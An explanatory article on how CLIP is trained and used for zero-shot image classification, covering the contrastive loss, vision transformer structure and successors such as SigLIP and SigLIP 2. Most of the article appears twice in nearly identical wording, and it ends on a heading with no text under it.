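# CLIP and the interpretability of vision-language models

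## How does CLIP learn to match images with text?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network takes in an image, the other takes in text, and each returns a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and captions from the web, so that a photograph gets a list similar to its own caption's but not to other captions'. This lets users sort images into any set of categories they can name, or find pictures from a description. Many chatbots that accept images also use a CLIP-style network to read them. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, call it arguably the default choice for that job.

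CLIP recognises a dog using hundreds of millions of numerical weights set during training, rather than rules written by people. The weights come without labels, so interpretability research tries to work out what computation they carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, which is that a person understands a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, or to reach another goal such as controlling it better. In one approach the paper describes, researchers split the network into components, guess what each one does, and test the guess. Another approach starts from a concept that people already have and looks for the component that corresponds to it. Both require researchers to know what the components are and what training pushed them to do.

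### Embeddings and cosine similarity

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length (768 numbers in the most widely used version), so a program can compare an image with a sentence directly. The vector space that holds both kinds of embedding is called the shared space.

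The comparison uses the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where the top is the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The dot product is 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Swap v for (4, −3) and the cosine is 0, because the arrows now stand at right angles. The value always lies between −1 and 1. If a program first divides every vector by its own length, a step known as normalisation, the plain dot product already equals the cosine.

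### The parts of a vision transformer

OpenAI trained eight image encoders. Five were ResNets, an older design that slides small filters across the image. Three were vision transformers, which feed pieces of the image to a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had introduced vision transformers a few months earlier. The example here is ViT-L/14, the largest of the three. L stands for "large", and 14 is the width of each piece in pixels.

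The encoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of square patches. Each of the 256 patches contains 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The encoder also includes one more vector alongside the 256 patch vectors, called the class token. It starts out identical for every image and corresponds to no part of the picture. It collects information from the patches, and its final value represents the whole image.

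The 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers, each with an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. At this model size, each attention block has 16 heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over all the positions, which add up to one, and uses them to average the information it extracts from those positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one part of a head's learned parameters determines where information comes from, while a separate part determines what the head copies and in what form it arrives.

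An MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, applies a fixed non-linear function to each number, and maps the result back to 1,024. The 4,096 units in the middle are neurons, and a neuron's activation is a single number.

Neither kind of block overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write layer ℓ as

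$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell$$

where MSA stands for the attention block with all its heads and LN for a rescaling step, layer normalisation. The running sum z is what Elhage and colleagues named the residual stream. They had small language models in mind, but the additive structure is the same in a vision transformer. The final class token is its starting value plus 48 additions, one from each attention block and one from each MLP block, and every attention addition splits further into 16 separate contributions from the heads. Much of the later work on CLIP depends on this bookkeeping.

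The text encoder is also a transformer. Its base size has 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 63 million weights. It splits a caption into at most 76 word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 49,152, and adds a marker at each end. Attention runs only from later positions to earlier ones, so only the end marker can draw on the whole caption, and its final vector represents the text.

### Four hundred million captions

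Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, why they had to build their own dataset. The two carefully labelled collections of captioned photographs then in use held about 100,000 training images each. A third collection, YFCC100M, had 100 million, but many of its titles were automatic file names and some of its descriptions were camera settings. Keeping only the images with natural English text left 15 million.

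They therefore collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they drew up 500,000 search queries from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, and the titles of popular articles. They then collected up to 20,000 pairs per query whose text contained it. Without this cap, a handful of very common words would have filled the dataset. No one labelled the images for this purpose; the captions are whatever people had written next to their pictures, so they are plentiful but erratic.

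### One step of training

OpenAI trained both encoders from random weights, rather than starting with an image network that could already recognise objects or a text network that had already learned language.

1. Draw a batch of N pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768. Take a random square crop of each image.
2. Run every image through the image encoder and every caption through the text encoder.
3. Multiply each output by a learned matrix, one for images and one for texts, that maps it into the shared space. These are the linear projections.
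4. Normalise all the vectors to length one.
5. Take the dot product of every image vector with every text vector. This fills an N by N table of cosines, with the true pairs on the diagonal.
6. Compute the loss, a number that is low when the diagonal stands out from the rest, and adjust all the weights slightly to lower it.

CLIP processes the image and the text separately until step 5. Because the image encoder has no access to the caption, its vector must contain whatever a caption might mention.

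The loss treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question: given this image, which of the N captions belongs to it? Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image i and text j. Following the notation of Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, the loss over the rows is

$$L_I=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

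The fraction is a softmax. It turns a row of cosines into positive numbers that add up to one, which one can read as probabilities, and the logarithm penalises a low probability for the true caption. The columns pose the reverse question (given this caption, which image?) and yield

$$L_T=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

CLIP's loss is the average of its image-to-text and text-to-image losses, $L=(L_I+L_T)/2$. It is called symmetric cross-entropy because it covers both directions. More broadly, the method is called contrastive training, which raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs in the same batch.

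The symbol τ is the temperature. Cosines are small numbers, and dividing them by τ stretches the differences between them before the softmax. OpenAI let training adjust τ together with the weights. The starting value of τ was 0.07, which multiplies each cosine by about 14, and OpenAI capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

Suppose a batch has three image-caption pairs, and one image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.15 with the other two.

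| Caption | Cosine | exp(cosine / 0.07) | Probability at τ = 0.07 | Probability at multiplier 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 72.7 | 0.74 | 0.99995 |
| Wrong, first | 0.20 | 17.4 | 0.18 | 0.00005 |
| Wrong, second | 0.15 | 8.5 | 0.09 | 0.0000003 |

At the starting temperature, this row contributes −log 0.74, or about 0.31, to the loss. The correction is proportional to the errors in the probabilities. It raises the true caption's cosine with a strength of 0.26, the gap between 0.74 and 1, and lowers the two wrong ones with strengths of 0.18 and 0.09. At a multiplier of 100, the same cosines leave almost nothing to correct. Only a wrong caption with a cosine close to the true caption's would still matter. One at 0.29, for example, would lower the true caption's probability to about 0.73. So as the multiplier grows, training concentrates on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Qin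 and colleagues describe the parameter's role in much the same way.

A real row has 32,767 wrong captions, so the size of the multiplier matters a lot. Suppose the true pair has a similarity of 0.30 and all the others are at exactly zero, a very clean separation. At τ = 0.07, a multiplier of about 14, the true caption still gets a probability of only about 0.002, because the tens of thousands of small terms in the denominator add up to far more than its own term. At a multiplier of 100, its probability is almost 1.

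The full table for one batch has more than a billion entries, so OpenAI spread the work over many processors, each of which computed only the part it needed. Going through the 400 million pairs 32 times took roughly 390,000 steps and, for the largest vision transformer, 12 days on 256 graphics processors. A large batch forces the model to make finer distinctions. In a small batch, the other captions might be about bridges and soup, and a crude notion of "dog" is enough to pick out the caption of a spaniel photograph. A batch of 32,768 captions will include other dogs. It may also include other spaniels, in which case the loss can count a good description as wrong. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) concede that the loss relies on a "noisy and imperfect" assumption that no caption fits another pair's image.

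The softmax depends only on the differences between cosines within a row or column. Adding 0.5 to all three cosines in the example, to get 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, would not change the probabilities. CLIP's training therefore only requires a matching image and text to have a higher cosine than the alternatives, even if that cosine is low. In practice, the cosines of true pairs stay low, and image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

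### Why OpenAI gave up on predicting captions

Before training CLIP to pick the right caption out of a list, Radford and colleagues tried the more obvious task of writing the caption. They trained an image encoder together with a transformer that predicted the caption word by word, and measured how fast the system learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

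Radford and colleagues first trained a transformer to predict the exact caption of each image. It had 63 million weights and used twice the computation of the image encoder beside it, yet it learned to recognize the ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a much simpler system that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order (a "bag of words"). They attributed this to the difficulty of the task. People write many different things next to a picture, so much of the network's training goes toward predicting phrasing that the image does not determine.

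Next they kept the bag-of-words encoding of the text but trained the model to predict which caption belongs to the image instead of which words the caption contains. This brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency over word prediction with the same encoding. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP* (2021), reports a gain of four to ten times from the contrastive (matching) objective in small and medium experiments, and another threefold gain from using a vision transformer instead of a ResNet.

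Matching images with captions takes less compute than writing captions, and it also requires the network to learn less. A network that writes "a red cup on a blue table" must assign each colour to the right object, but one that only has to find this caption among 32,768 others can usually do so by detecting a cup, a table and two colours, because the batch is unlikely to contain a caption with the colours swapped. CLIP could still learn to encode which colour belongs to which object, but its training does little to encourage this. Finding out whether the trained model does so requires examining its internals or testing it.

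### Zero-shot classification

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of outputs, one for each category in its training data, so adding a category requires new labelled examples and more training. CLIP can classify images into new categories without either, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a short text, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder converts each text into an embedding. The image encoder does the same for the image. CLIP then chooses the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. If the user wants probabilities, the softmax used in training can compute them from the similarities.

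Mathematically, this is a linear classifier. It has one vector of weights per class and predicts the class with the largest dot product. Unusually, the text encoder generates these weights from words, whereas a conventional classifier fits them to labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues describe training in the same terms, with each batch as a new classification problem that has 32,768 classes, each defined by a sentence and containing a single example.

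The wording of the text affects how accurately CLIP classifies images. ImageNet contains two classes named "crane", the bird and the machine, and the word alone does not distinguish them. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed, but without context the text encoder cannot distinguish it from the athlete. Single words are also rare among the captions CLIP trained on, which are mostly sentences. Putting "a photo of a" before the class name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings for each class added another 3.5 points.

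With these aids, the best CLIP model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly in 2021. This matched the original ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, none of which CLIP had used. The comparison made the result famous, though by then ResNet-50 was far from the best classifier available. Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP with an earlier zero-shot system, Visual N-Grams from 2017, which had reached 11.5%. CLIP had ten times the data of Visual N-Grams and probably more than a thousand times the training computation, so the improvement should not be credited to the contrastive loss alone, and Radford and colleagues do not do so.

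The same method did badly on some other tasks. OpenAI reported that CLIP was only slightly better than guessing at counting objects and at estimating the distance to the nearest car. CLIP correctly identified 88% of handwritten digits, which hardly any web captions describe, while people identify 99.75%.

### SigLIP, and the encoders in use in 2026

CLIP's softmax has a practical cost. The probability of one pair depends on every other entry in its row and column, so the processors that share a batch have to exchange embeddings and normalise over the whole of it. Zhai and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed the dependence. Their model, SigLIP, treats each cell of the table as a yes-or-no question of its own: do this image and this text belong together? With $z_{ij}=1$ for a true pair and $-1$ for any other, and with normalised image and text vectors $x_i$ and $y_j$, the loss is

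$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\right)}$$

The function inside the logarithm is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between zero and one. The multiplier t plays the same role as CLIP's inverse temperature and starts at 10. The bias b, which CLIP's loss does not have, starts at −10. Training adjusts both t and b.

The bias b is included because nearly all image-caption pairs are mismatches. At the start of training, most cosines are near zero, so without a bias every pair would get a match probability of about one half. The 32,767 wrong captions in a row would then add about 22,700 to the loss, and the first training steps would go almost entirely to lowering these probabilities. With b at −10, the initial match probability is about 0.00005, close to the true rate of one in 32,768, and the same wrong captions add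 only about 1.5. For the three cosines in the earlier example, these starting values give match probabilities of 0.0009, 0.0003 and 0.0002. They do not add up to one because each caption is now scored independently.

In experiments on the same data, the sigmoid loss did better than the softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the difference shrank as batches grew. SigLIP performed best with batches of 32,000 pairs, while the softmax version needed 98,000 to reach its peak, which was no higher. Both did worse with batches of about 307,000. The sigmoid loss had a clearer advantage in memory use, since four of Google's TPU chips could hold a batch of 4,096 with it and 2,048 with the softmax.

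In February 2025 Google DeepMind released SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the sigmoid loss and adds two training tasks. In the first, a second network reads the image encoder's patch vectors and writes captions, including captions for marked regions of the picture. OpenAI had dropped captioning because it took too much compute. In the second, used for the last fifth of training, the encoder is given a small crop or a half-masked image and learns to reproduce the vectors that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full picture. Both tasks are meant to improve the information about individual places in the image, which matching whole captions does little to encourage. Methods carried over from CLIP may need adjusting because SigLIP 2, like SigLIP, has no class token and forms the image vector with a final attention layer that pools the patches.

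Tschannen and colleagues list zero-shot results on ImageNet for models of similar size, with images of 224 or 256 pixels:

| Encoder | Main change from CLIP | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | – | 75.5% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | rebuilt training data | 79.2% |
| SigLIP L/16 | sigmoid loss, other data | 80.5% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | captioning and self-supervised losses added | 82.5% |

The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%. These differences do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the training data also changed. For example, *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) attributes the advantage of Meta's MetaCLIP over CLIP to a better-filtered set of image-text pairs.

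## How does CLIP learn to match images with text?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network takes in an image, the other takes in a piece of text, and each returns a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and captions from the web, so that the list for a picture is similar to the list for its own caption but not to the lists for other pictures' captions. This lets CLIP sort images into any set of categories a user can name, or find pictures from a description. Many chatbots that accept images also use a CLIP-style network to read them. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, call it arguably the default choice for that job.

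CLIP recognises a dog using hundreds of millions of numerical weights, which were set by training rather than by hand and have no labels explaining what they do. Interpretability research tries to work out what computation such weights carry out. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat a network's decisions as understood when a person can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach another goal, such as controlling it better. In one approach they describe, researchers split the network into components, guess what each component does, and test the guess. In another, researchers start from a concept that people already have and look for the component that corresponds to it. Both approaches require knowing what the components are and what training pushed them to do.

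### Embeddings and cosine similarity

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder is a network that turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the input. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length (768 numbers in the version described below), so a program can compare an image with a sentence directly. The vector space in which they are compared is called the shared space.

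The comparison uses the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where the top is the dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The dot product is 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Swap v for (4, −3) and the cosine is 0, because the arrows now stand at right angles. The value always lies between −1 and 1. If a program first divides every vector by its own length, a step known as normalisation, the plain dot product already equals the cosine.

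### The parts of a vision transformer

OpenAI trained eight image encoders. Five were ResNets, an older design that slides small filters across the picture. The other three were vision transformers, which feed pieces of an image to a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) had introduced this design a few months earlier. The example here is ViT-L/14, the largest of the three. L stands for "large" and 14 is the width of a piece in pixels.

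The encoder divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 square patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 588 numbers. A learned matrix turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a learned vector that depends on the patch's position in the grid, because the position would otherwise be lost. The encoder also includes one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and corresponds to no part of the picture. The class token collects information from the patches, and its final value represents the whole image.

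The 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. At this model size, each attention block has 16 heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over all the positions, which add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what it extracts from them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one part of the head determines where information comes from, and a separate part determines what the head copies and in what form it arrives.

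An MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, applies a fixed non-linear function to each number, and maps the result back to 1,024. The 4,096 units in the middle are neurons, and a neuron's activation is a single number.

Neither kind of block overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write layer ℓ as

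$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell$$

where MSA stands for the attention block with all its heads and LN for a rescaling step, layer normalisation. The running sum z is what Elhage and colleagues named the residual stream. They had small language models in mind, but the additive structure is the same in a vision transformer. The final class token is its starting value plus 48 additions, one from each attention block and one from each MLP block, and every attention addition splits further into 16 separate contributions from the heads. Much of the later work on CLIP depends on this bookkeeping.

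The text encoder is also a transformer, with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 63 million weights in its base size. It breaks a caption into at most 76 word fragments from a vocabulary of 49,152 and puts a marker at each end. Attention runs only from later fragments to earlier ones, so the end marker can draw on the whole caption. The end marker's final vector represents the text.

### Four hundred million captions

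In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain that they had to build their own dataset because existing ones had too few images with useful text. The two carefully labelled collections of captioned photographs then in use held about 100,000 training images each. A third, YFCC100M, had 100 million, but many of its "titles" were automatic file names and some of its "descriptions" recorded camera settings. Only 15 million of its images had natural English text.

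CLIP's developers collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they compiled 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and adding common two-word phrases and the titles of popular articles. They then looked for pairs whose text contained one of the queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. This cap kept a few very common words from filling much of the dataset. The captions are text people had already written next to their pictures, not labels made for training, so they are plentiful but inconsistent.

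### One step of training

OpenAI trained both encoders from random weights, rather than starting with networks that could already recognise objects or had already learned language.

1. Draw a batch of N pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768. Take a random square crop of each image.
2. Run every image through the image encoder and every caption through the text encoder.
3. Multiply each output by a learned matrix, one for images and one for texts, that maps it into the shared space. These are the linear projections.
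4. Normalise all the vectors to length one.
5. Take the dot product of every image vector with every text vector. This fills an N by N table of cosines, with the true pairs on the diagonal.
6. Compute the loss, a number that is low when the diagonal stands out from the rest, and adjust all the weights slightly to lower it.

CLIP processes the image and the text separately until step 5. The image encoder gets no input from the caption, so its vector must already represent whatever a caption might mention.

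The loss treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question: given this image, which of the N captions belongs to it? Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image i and text j. In the form that Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, give it, the loss over the rows is

$$L_I=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

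The fraction is a softmax. It turns a row of cosines into positive numbers that add up to one, which one can read as probabilities, and the logarithm penalises a low probability for the true caption. The columns correspond to the reverse question (given this caption, which image?) and yield

$$L_T=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

CLIP's loss is the average of $L_I$ and $L_T$, $L=(L_I+L_T)/2$. It is called symmetric cross-entropy because it covers both directions, matching images to texts and texts to images. Training with this loss is a form of contrastive training, which raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs in the same batch.

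Cosines are small numbers, and dividing them by the temperature τ stretches the differences between them before the softmax. OpenAI let training adjust τ together with the weights, starting from 0.07, which multiplies each cosine by about 14. The team capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

Suppose that, in a batch of three image-caption pairs, an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.15 with the other two.

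| Caption | Cosine | exp(cosine / 0.07) | Probability at τ = 0.07 | Probability at multiplier 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.30 | 72.7 | 0.74 | 0.99995 |
| Wrong, first | 0.20 | 17.4 | 0.18 | 0.00005 |
| Wrong, second | 0.15 | 8.5 | 0.09 | 0.0000003 |

At the starting temperature, this row contributes −log 0.74, or about 0.31, to the loss. Training then adjusts each cosine in proportion to the error in its probability. It raises the true caption's cosine with a strength of 0.26, the gap between 0.74 and 1, and lowers the two wrong ones with strengths of 0.18 and 0.09. At a multiplier of 100, the same cosines leave almost nothing to correct. Only a wrong caption with a cosine close to the true one would still matter. For example, one at 0.29 would lower the true caption's probability to about 0.73. As the multiplier grows, training therefore concentrates on pairs that are hard to tell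 apart. Qin and colleagues describe the parameter's role in much the same way.

A real row has 32,767 wrong captions, so the multiplier has a large effect. Even if the true pair is very clearly separated, with a similarity of 0.30 while all the others are exactly zero, the true caption gets a probability of only about 0.002 at τ = 0.07 (a multiplier of about 14). This is because the tens of thousands of small terms in the denominator add up to far more than the true pair's term. At a multiplier of 100, the probability is almost one.

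The full table for one batch has more than a billion entries. OpenAI split the work across many processors, each computing only the part of the table it needed. Training went through the 400 million pairs 32 times, in roughly 390,000 steps. For the largest vision transformer, this took 12 days on 256 graphics processors.

A large batch pushes CLIP to learn finer distinctions. In a small batch, the other captions might be about bridges and soup, so a crude notion of "dog" is enough to match a photograph of a spaniel with its caption. A batch of 32,768 captions will include other dogs. It may also include other spaniels, in which case the loss can count an accurate description as wrong. The loss assumes that no caption fits another pair's image, an assumption that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call "noisy and imperfect" in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*.

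The softmax depends only on the differences between cosines within a row or column, so adding 0.5 to all three cosines in the example, making them 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, would not change the probabilities. CLIP's training therefore required only that a matching image and text have a higher cosine than the alternatives, even if that cosine was low. In the finished model, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation researchers call the modality gap.

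### Why OpenAI gave up on predicting captions

CLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image out of a list, but Radford and colleagues first tried the more obvious task of writing the caption. They trained an image encoder together with a transformer that predicted the caption's words, and measured how fast the system learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

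Radford and colleagues' captioning transformer had 63 million weights and used twice the computation of the image encoder beside it. Yet it learned the ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a much simpler system that predicted only a "bag of words", meaning which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. They attributed this to the difficulty of predicting a caption's exact wording. People write many different things next to a picture, and much of the phrasing doesn't depend on the image.

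Next, the researchers kept the bag-of-words encoding of the text but trained the model to predict which caption belongs to the image instead of which words the caption contains. This brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency over word prediction with the same text encoding, not over the captioning transformer. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, reported that the contrastive objective was four to ten times more efficient in small and medium experiments, and that the vision transformer gave another threefold gain over a ResNet.

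Matching captions to images requires a network to learn less than writing captions does. To write "a red cup on a blue table", a network must assign each colour to the right object. To pick this caption out of a batch of 32,768, it can usually rely on the presence of a cup, a table and the two colours, because the batch is unlikely to contain the same caption with the colours swapped. The loss therefore does little to make CLIP encode which colour belongs to which object, though it doesn't prevent it from doing so. Finding out whether the trained model encodes this requires testing it or examining its internals.

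### Zero-shot classification

An ordinary image classifier has a fixed list of outputs, one for each category in its training data, and adding a category requires new labelled examples and more training. CLIP can classify images into new categories without either, which is called zero-shot classification. The user turns each class name into a short text such as "a photo of a dog", then runs the texts through the text encoder and the image through the image encoder. CLIP predicts the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. The softmax used in training can convert these similarities into probabilities.

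Mathematically, this is a linear classifier. It has one vector of weights per class and picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the image embedding. Unusually, the text encoder generates these weights from words, whereas a conventional classifier learns them from labelled images. Radford and colleagues describe training in similar terms. Each batch is in effect a new classification problem with 32,768 classes, each defined by a sentence and illustrated by a single image.

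The wording of the text affects CLIP's accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine, and in a dataset of pets "boxer" is a breed, but without that context it could also mean the athlete. Single words are also rare among the captions CLIP trained on, which are mostly sentences. Putting "a photo of a" before the class name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings for each class added another 3.5 points.

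With these aids, the best CLIP model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly in 2021. Visual N-Grams, the 2017 zero-shot system that Radford and colleagues used for comparison, had reached 11.5%. CLIP also had ten times the data of Visual N-Grams and probably more than a thousand times the training computation, so the contrastive loss alone does not explain the jump, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge. The result became famous because it equalled that of the original ResNet-50, a well-known classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 had learned from. The best classifier of the time, however, scored 88.4%.

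OpenAI reported that the same method did only slightly better than guessing at counting objects and at estimating the distance to the nearest car. CLIP also identified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. Its training data included hardly any images like these.

### SigLIP, and the encoders in use in 2026

CLIP's softmax has a practical cost. The probability of one pair depends on every other entry in its row and column, so the processors that share a batch have to exchange embeddings and normalise over the whole of it. Zhai and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed the dependence. Their model, SigLIP, treats each cell of the table as a yes-or-no question of its own: do this image and this text belong together? With $z_{ij}=1$ for a true pair and $-1$ for any other, and with normalised image and text vectors $x_i$ and $y_j$, the loss is

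$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\right)}$$

The function inside the logarithm is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between zero and one. The multiplier t serves as the inverse temperature, as in CLIP, and starts at 10. The bias b, which CLIP's loss lacks, starts at −10. Training adjusts both t and b.

The loss includes a bias because nearly all image-caption pairs are mismatches. At the start of training, most cosines are near zero. Without a bias, every pair would get a match probability of one half, and the 32,767 wrong captions in a row would together add about 22,700 to the loss. The first training steps would then almost entirely correct this bad default. With b at −10, the default probability is about 0.00005, close to the true rate of one in 32,768, and the same wrong captions add only about 1.5. For the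 three cosines in the earlier example, the starting values give match probabilities of 0.0009, 0.0003 and 0.0002. These do not have to add up to one, because each caption's probability is now computed separately.

In experiments on the same data, the sigmoid loss did better than the softmax at smaller batch sizes, and the difference shrank as batches grew. SigLIP performed best with batches of 32,000 pairs, while the softmax version peaked at 98,000 and did no better there. Both did worse with batches of about 307,000. The sigmoid loss had a clearer advantage in memory use, since four of Google's TPU chips could hold a batch of 4,096 pairs with it and 2,048 with the softmax.

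*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), released by Google DeepMind in February 2025, keeps the sigmoid loss and adds other training tasks. During training, a second network reads the image encoder's patch vectors and writes captions, including captions for marked regions of the picture. OpenAI had dropped captioning because it took too much compute, but here it supplements the matching task. For the last fifth of training, the encoder also sees a partial view or a half-masked image and learns to reproduce the vectors that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full picture. Both additions are meant to help the encoder capture more about individual parts of the image, which matching whole captions does little to encourage. SigLIP 2 also forms its image vector with a final attention layer that pools the patches, instead of reading it off a class token, which matters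 when applying methods developed for CLIP.

Tschannen and colleagues list zero-shot results on ImageNet for models of similar size, with images of 224 or 256 pixels:

| Encoder | Main change from CLIP | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | – | 75.5% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | rebuilt training data | 79.2% |
| SigLIP L/16 | sigmoid loss, other data | 80.5% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | captioning and self-supervised losses added | 82.5% |

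The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%. These differences do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the training data also changed, which can also affect results. For example, *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) attributes the advantage of Meta's MetaCLIP over CLIP to a better-filtered set of image-text pairs.

By 2026, most contrastive encoders in common use were these successors. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 image encoders by attaching each one separately to three small language models. Of the 70, 43 had learned from captions: 15 versions of SigLIP 2, 15 of MetaCLIP 2 (Meta's multilingual follow-up), nine of MetaCLIP, three of Meta's Perception Encoder, and one OpenAI CLIP. The SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families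 ranked highest. Interpretability researchers have also begun to test several encoders side by side, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) covers CLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2. Some competing encoders are not contrastive. AIMv2, for example, learns by generating image patches and text (*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

The original CLIP compares better with newer models than its ImageNet score would suggest. Yang and colleagues measured an average of 49.8 across eleven benchmarks for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with Qwen2.5, one of the three language models. MetaCLIP 2 at the same size and resolution scored 49.5, and the best SigLIP 2 model, with a larger encoder and 512-pixel images, scored 55.0.

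## Why did interpretability research on vision-language models turn to CLIP?

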